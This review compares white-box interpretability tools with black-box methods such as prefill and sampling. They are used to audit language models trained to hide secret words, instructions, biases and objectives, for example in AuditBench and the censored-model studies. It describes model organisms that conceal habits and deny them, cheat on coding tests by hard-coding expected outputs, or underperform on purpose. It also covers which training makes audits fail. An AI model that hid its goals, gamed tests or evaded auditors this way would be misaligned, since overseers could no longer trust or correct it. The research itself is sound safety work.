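Wang and colleagues then repeated the audit with nine methods on both versions of each model. They report whether a method improved more on the models whose general quality recovered more. They do not report each method's average accuracy before and after retraining, so it is still unknown whether RelP stayed ahead or prefill caught up.

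This comparison of changes avoids a misleading pattern in the original models, which were easier to audit with almost every method if they had better general abilities. The pattern arose because simple rules are easier to find and also do less damage to the model during training. It appeared even with sampling alone, where the auditor reads only ten correct answers and can't benefit from the model's general knowledge. After the researchers accounted for how well a single field could reproduce each rule, the correlations between general abilities and audit accuracy nearly disappeared.

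The table shows what share of the variation in each method's change is explained by four measures of model quality, beyond what the number of fields in the rule explains. The measures are general knowledge, conversation quality, how natural the model's reasoning looks, and whether its activations reveal what it was trained on.

| Method | Variation explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 25% | 0.0002 |
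| Circuit tracing | 16% | 0.008 |
| RelP | 14% | 0.024 |
| SAE features | 9% | 0.15 |
| Similarity to input tokens | 4% | 0.55 |
| Prefill | 2% | 0.76 |
| Nearest neighbor | 2% | 0.85 |
| Plain gradients | 1% | 0.91 |
| Sampling alone | 1% | 0.95 |

Only the results for the logit lens and circuit tracing remain significant after correction for testing nine methods. The circuit tracing result is fragile, because leaving out a single model can raise its p-value to 0.23. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that regained more general knowledge and conversation quality. RelP showed the opposite tendency for conversation quality, but that result was not significant after the correction.

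One three-field model shows how retraining could make the logit lens more useful. The model's rule used brand, seat count and price, and it rejected 84% of BMWs. Before retraining, "BMW" appeared among the lens's top 50 tokens for the rejected BMWs, at an average rank of about 23. After retraining, its average rank for these cars was about 8, and it no longer appeared in the top 50 for the two BMWs that the model accepted.

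This changed the auditor's conclusions. With the original model's lens output, four of five runs produced a rule that used only price and was 56% accurate. With the retrained model's output, four of five runs produced rules that used both brand and price and were 74–77% accurate. So the lens's failure on the original models may be partly due to how those models were trained. But the researchers chose this model as an illustration, and they do not show that the lens beats sampling on the retrained models overall.

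A single audit is also noisy. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP auditor five times on another three-field model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule almost every time, and none was fully correct. The researchers therefore discarded the best and worst of five runs for each model and averaged the other three. If every model varied this much, an average over 240 models with one run each would have a standard error of about one percentage point. That is small compared with RelP's lead over sampling, but larger than most of the differences between sampling, SAE features and the logit lens.

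## Comparisons on hidden facts, biases and objectives

The prompt in the car benchmark lists every possible factor, so the auditor only has to choose among ten fields. In other tests, the model hides a word, a fact about the user, a habit or a bias, and the auditor has no such list. White-box tools often work better than reading a plain transcript in these tests, but the best black-box methods usually do better than both. Some of the strongest white-box results also depended on how researchers had trained the test models.

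### Guessing a secret word

In the pilot study by Cywiński and colleagues, each of 20 Gemma 2 models played a game in which it gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to write. The models also learned never to confirm a correct guess.

The researchers tried each method on ten prompts or responses per model. The table shows how often a single attempt found the word and how many models had at least one successful attempt out of ten.

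| Method | Single attempt | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Prefill, before the game | 2.0% | 15% |
| Prefill, after three turns of the game | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35% | 75% |
| SAE, top feature | 12% | 35% |
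| SAE, top five features | 35% | 55% |

A second model that read only the hints found the secret word for 95% of the models. The logit lens found the word for fewer models, even when it was allowed five words per response, or up to 50 candidates per model, compared with ten for the second model. The game also suits the lens unusually well, because every secret word is a single token and the model has to represent it internally to write hints.

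Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to the guesser's success, because a model hiding an objective would not give hints about it. That is a fair point about harder cases, but the activations weren't needed in this one. The prefill results also show that a black-box method can depend heavily on its details, since playing three turns first raised the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 57.5%.

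### Three kinds of secret

The larger follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Some played the same word game. Another followed an extra instruction written into its prompt in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but would not reveal it. Others answered questions as if they knew the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

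The auditor was always smaller than the model it audited, to mimic people overseeing a system more capable than themselves. It was given the kind of secret to look for and received one transcript per trial, with or without a tool's output. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored each of the five from 0 to 100 for how close it was to the real instruction, and only the best score counted.

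There were two sets of prompts. Ordinary prompts asked for a hint or posed an everyday question, so the reply could contain clues to the model's secret. Direct prompts pressed the model for the secret, and it usually either refused or revealed it. The table shows average scores. Guessing the gender at random would score 50.

| What the auditor received | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
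|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Similarity to token embeddings | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| SAE features, as labels | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| SAE features, as tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Prefill | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
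| Model writes the user's next message | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

White-box tools beat the plain transcript in most columns, sometimes by a wide margin, but no single tool did well on all three secrets. SAE labels were the best white-box source for gender but among the worst for the instruction. The logit lens made the auditor worse at guessing the instruction from ordinary prompts. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect could easily have picked the wrong tool.

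On direct prompts, prefill and a related method, in which the model continues the conversation as the user, scored above 95 for the instruction and the gender. The second method probably worked because the model was trained to keep secrets as the assistant, and this training doesn't carry over when it writes as the user. Adding random noise to the activations barely helped.

Every method failed on direct prompts about the secret word, partly because a model can refuse without representing the word internally. Fine-tuning had also strongly suppressed the English word, and the researchers think this is why prefill failed too. Asking for the word in another language improved the result.

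The tools probably look more useful than they would with a stronger auditor. On ordinary prompts, an auditor with 4 billion parameters guessed the word from a transcript 42% of the time, and a stronger one might have needed less help. The small auditors were also easily misled. When the researchers gave them readings from the original Gemma model, which had not been trained on the secret, their score on the word fell from 42% to between 9% and 30%. The researchers acknowledge that a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets without any special method.

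### Traces left by narrow training

An earlier draft of the same paper reported that white-box tools worked much better on the secret-word models, which at that point had trained only on data about the game. When the researchers later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the advantage on direct prompts mostly disappeared. They now describe the earlier results as unrealistic. Cywiński and colleagues also trained the pilot's models only on the game, so the pilot's white-box scores may be too high.

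Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain where the advantage came from. They took 33 test models with various hidden facts and tendencies, and ran each one and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

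δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

δ was related to the hidden training even though the web text was not. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, δ decoded to words such as "Culinary". Across the test models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position related to the training topic. Steering a model along δ made it write text that resembled its training data.

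Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had learned. The agent got at least the broad topic right for 91% of the models when it had the readings and could ask each model five questions, compared with 39% when it had no readings but could ask 50 questions. This is one of the largest advantages that any white-box method has shown over sampling, but the method needs access to the original model, and the result applies to models with unusually narrow training.

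The cause seems to be overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict its training data better by representing "cakes" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, the researchers replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's value. With d for the direction of δ, scaled to length 1:

h_new = h_fine-tuned + [(h_original − h_fine-tuned) · d] d

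All three tested models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, a small Gemma 3 model, did not improve on ordinary text, but replacing almost any direction disrupted it.

This also explains why mixing in other data helps. If ten of every eleven training examples are about something else, a constant signal for "cakes" makes most predictions worse, so training reduces it. Adding just one unrelated example for every ten on the topic made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably name the topic. But mixing in other data also made some models, especially a small Llama model, learn their false facts less well.

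Models given ordinary chat training showed few or no such traces, so a white-box tool that reads these traces may succeed on a test model and find nothing in a commercial one.

### Hidden habits and objectives

Human teams have also carried out audits, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. In the first, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams the model that exploits supposed biases in its scoring system. The teams did not know the model's hidden objective, and three of the four found it. In the second, black-box access was not enough for teams to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, so sampling does not always work.

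The success of three teams doesn't show which tools they needed, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, which can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. They trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits. One habit is flattering every user, another is defending Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a third is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

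Each habit came in four versions. The models learned it from either conversations that showed it or 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained them not to confess it, either by having them imitate unrevealing answers or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises revealing ones.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the habit. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

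| Available to the auditor | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefill, raw text completion or writing as the user, run by the auditor itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefill, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

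In the most successful conditions, a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results. The helper made a much bigger difference than the prompting methods did on their own. The comparison with white-box tools is uneven because most of them read the model's activations on a fixed set of 50 general prompts instead. A helper that chose more varied prompts for them might have narrowed the gap.

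White-box tools helped only on models that had learned their habit from documents and their secrecy by imitation. On these models, the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. When the habit was learned from conversations instead, the tools made almost no difference, and on both versions trained with KTO they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any version.

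The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Black-box tools therefore also succeeded mostly on the easier models. With a helper, text completion found the habit in more than 80% of audits on models trained on documents, probably partly because a model continuing raw text tends to reproduce documents.

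One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with SAE features, 14 with an Activation Oracle and 15 with prefill and a helper. SAE features about AI governance gave the auditor a topic to ask about. No white-box tool helped the auditor find another habit, praising Anthropic researchers. Having the model write the user's messages revealed this habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. In those messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A general prompt would rarely bring up that subject, so the activations may have contained nothing about it.

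### When the auditor has the evidence but misses the habit

Some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden habit but didn't help the auditor find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could complete raw text, it never did. When it used prefill, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Helper models solved much of this problem by doing the work automatically.

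A tool can also distract an auditor from better approaches. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. They found the model's habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found its concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering for honesty hurt the auditors' results more, because the steered models often produced false confessions that the auditors spent their time investigating.

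An auditor may see relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results and presenting this as a real solution. The SAE produced a closely related feature, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

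This gap complicates the results for every tool that produces long lists, including circuit tracing on the car models. It also means that finding the relevant line in a tool's output after learning the answer doesn't show that the tool is useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used such quick checks on 12 of the models while developing their tools, but judged the tools by complete audits.

### Biased medical decisions

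Wang and colleagues, who retrained the car models, also built test models for a more realistic kind of decision factor. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases:

| Bias | Models | Written reasoning uses the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients get low-intensity medication | 61 | 79% |
| Women get a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% |
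| Young patients get aggressive treatment | 43 | 9% |

For each bias, the training data also included cases where the patient belonged to another group and the target answer was the clinically correct one. A model qualified only if it usually gave the biased answer when the patient fit the description and gave it much less often otherwise (for age and race, at least 60% and at most 30% of the time). The patient's group is therefore a decision factor in the strict sense, though a weaker one than the fields in the car models. The 163 models are variants of three biases, with different training methods, settings and random seeds, so they amount to far fewer than 163 independent tests.

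The researchers trained the models only on answers, so any written reasoning came from abilities the models already had. The last column shows how often that reasoning used the bias when a model gave the biased answer.

The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, started with ten of the model's answers: three for patients who triggered the bias, two for matched patients who did not, and five to unrelated questions. It could then write its own cases and see how the model answered. In some conditions it could also request readings from the Jacobian lens or an SAE, or responses steered towards honesty. A judge scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

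With only black-box access, the auditor did best on race and worst on age, the same order as in the table. Across models, its score had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the written reasoning used the bias. With only three biases, much of this correlation could come from other differences between them. But it is plausible that a bias is easier to find when the model writes it down, for example by saying that it chose a dose because the patient is Asian.

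All three white-box tools helped on race, where the model's reasoning already revealed the most. They did not help on age, where the auditor needed them most, and steering lowered the average score there by 0.21.

In one successful audit on race, the model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and wrote that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. The black-box auditor concluded only that the model made dangerous errors. The auditor with the Jacobian lens also saw the words "Asians", "ethnicity", "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", and correctly described a tendency to underdose. The score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. Most of the evidence was already in the model's written reasoning, but the lens made the direction of the error easier to see.

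In an audit on age, steering lowered the auditor's score from 3.11 to 1.00. One question was about a patient taking valproic acid, but the steered model wrote about lithium, which the question never mentioned. In one run, the auditor used its entire budget on the idea that the model favoured lithium for bipolar disorder. The auditor did not vary the patient's age in any of the three runs.

The black-box auditor could also have run the obvious experiment, changing the age and nothing else. But it used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, so it was probably a weaker baseline than it could have been.

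### The same habit with different training

The clinical study includes a reanalysis of the *Model Organism Lottery*, a set of test models by Szablewski and colleagues (2026). Each is a version of a one-billion-parameter model trained to have one of three harmless quirks: giving false advice about baking cakes, bringing up Italian food or bringing up submarines. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and found that the results of interpretability tools depended strongly on the method.

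In 19 of these models, Wang and colleagues measured how much probability the logit lens gave to words related to the quirk. Within each quirk, this probability tended to be higher in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). The results for Activation Oracles showed no clear pattern.

Much of this is due to the training method. Models trained with DPO, the method used to retrain the car models, kept more of their abilities than models trained to imitate examples. Given one model of each kind with the same quirk, the lens would do better on the DPO model 96% of the time. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from 19 small models, but a benchmark that used only one training method could clearly underrate or overrate the lens.

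The study's results also conflict with the advice to mix in unrelated data. Adding chat data to the clinical models' training made their written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the reasoning took on the chat data's formatting. The clinical models had almost no traces of the kind that Minder and colleagues found, so the extra data had little to fix. It also didn't help the cake models trained on documents. With or without the extra data, 20–25% of their decoded words were about baking.

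The car models also had few such traces, about 1% of decoded words, so RelP's lead on these models is unlikely to come from this artefact. The traces may be rare because the car and clinical models learned only to produce a short answer. A constant signal for the topic helps a model predict a long document about cakes, but not whether the next word is "yes" or "no".

### Facts that models learned to censor

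Some models that hide facts were not built as tests. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used 90 questions on such topics and a list of more than 1,500 facts, taken from an uncensored model, that a good answer might mention.

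In tests on two Qwen3 models, the most reliable ways to get true answers were to have the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, to put examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and to fine-tune the model on honest answers to unrelated questions. Ten ordinary responses to each question revealed 26% of the facts in the smaller model, and ten responses after honesty fine-tuning revealed 73%. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but the auditor doesn't have to interpret any activations.

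The two prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the model write as the user did worse here than asking it directly, although it had uncovered more than 95% of the secrets in two of the earlier tests. The Qwen3 models either stopped early or continued with another censored answer. A prompting method that uncovers what researchers trained a model to hide may therefore fail on a model trained by a company.

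SAE features revealed very little. The researchers hid keywords about China from the model that wrote the feature labels, so that the SAE could not succeed just by working as a keyword search. A few features seemed to add something, but most labels only described the words that activated the feature.

Probes did better, but on the easier task of detecting whether a given answer was false. Their training data consisted of pairs of prompts in which the model made the same statement, once when instructed to be accurate and once when instructed to be inaccurate. The data had nothing to do with China, but the probes could still recognise censored answers. They were nearly as accurate as the black-box alternative for the smaller model and less accurate for the larger one.

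The black-box alternative was to show the model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored. Asking the model to confess to its own mistakes was less reliable, and the smaller Qwen3 model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. The probes' main advantage is that they need little compute, since the model doesn't have to write a second response.

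The choice of questions probably favoured sampling, because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones the models always refused. For questions that were always refused, the researchers expected a white-box method to work best, namely removing the direction in the activations associated with refusing.

### Race and gender in hiring

Sampling is enough to detect a bias in hiring decisions, but activations can help to explain and remove it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview a job applicant, and changed only the details that signalled race or gender. The models showed little bias when given simple prompts that warned against discrimination. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction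 to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the bias. An auditor who sampled only with simple prompts would also have missed it. Black-box tests can therefore fail because the prompts are unrealistic, even when the method is sound.

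Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of several open models. They used a separate set of artificial cases to find a direction u for race and another for gender, based on the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along each direction:

v_new = v + (b − v · u) u

If one group averages 3 along the direction for race and the other averages 1, the intervention sets every applicant's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. On a test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point and the Gemma 3 models lost between 1 and 3.7 points.

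This worked much better than removing SAE features for race did on the hospital notes Ahsan and Wallace studied. The tasks and models also differ, so the method may not be the only reason. One difference between the methods is that a single direction can capture information about race even if an SAE spreads it over many features with unrelated labels.

The intervention also helped answer a question that sampling had not settled. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some résumés and added membership of a college's alumni group. The models treated applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, differently from applicants from Georgetown and Emory. Swapping the colleges shows that the college affects the decision, but not whether the models are responding to race or to something else, such as the college's prestige or academic focus. When the researchers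 neutralised the direction for race, which they had found without using any data about colleges, the difference shrank considerably. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions.
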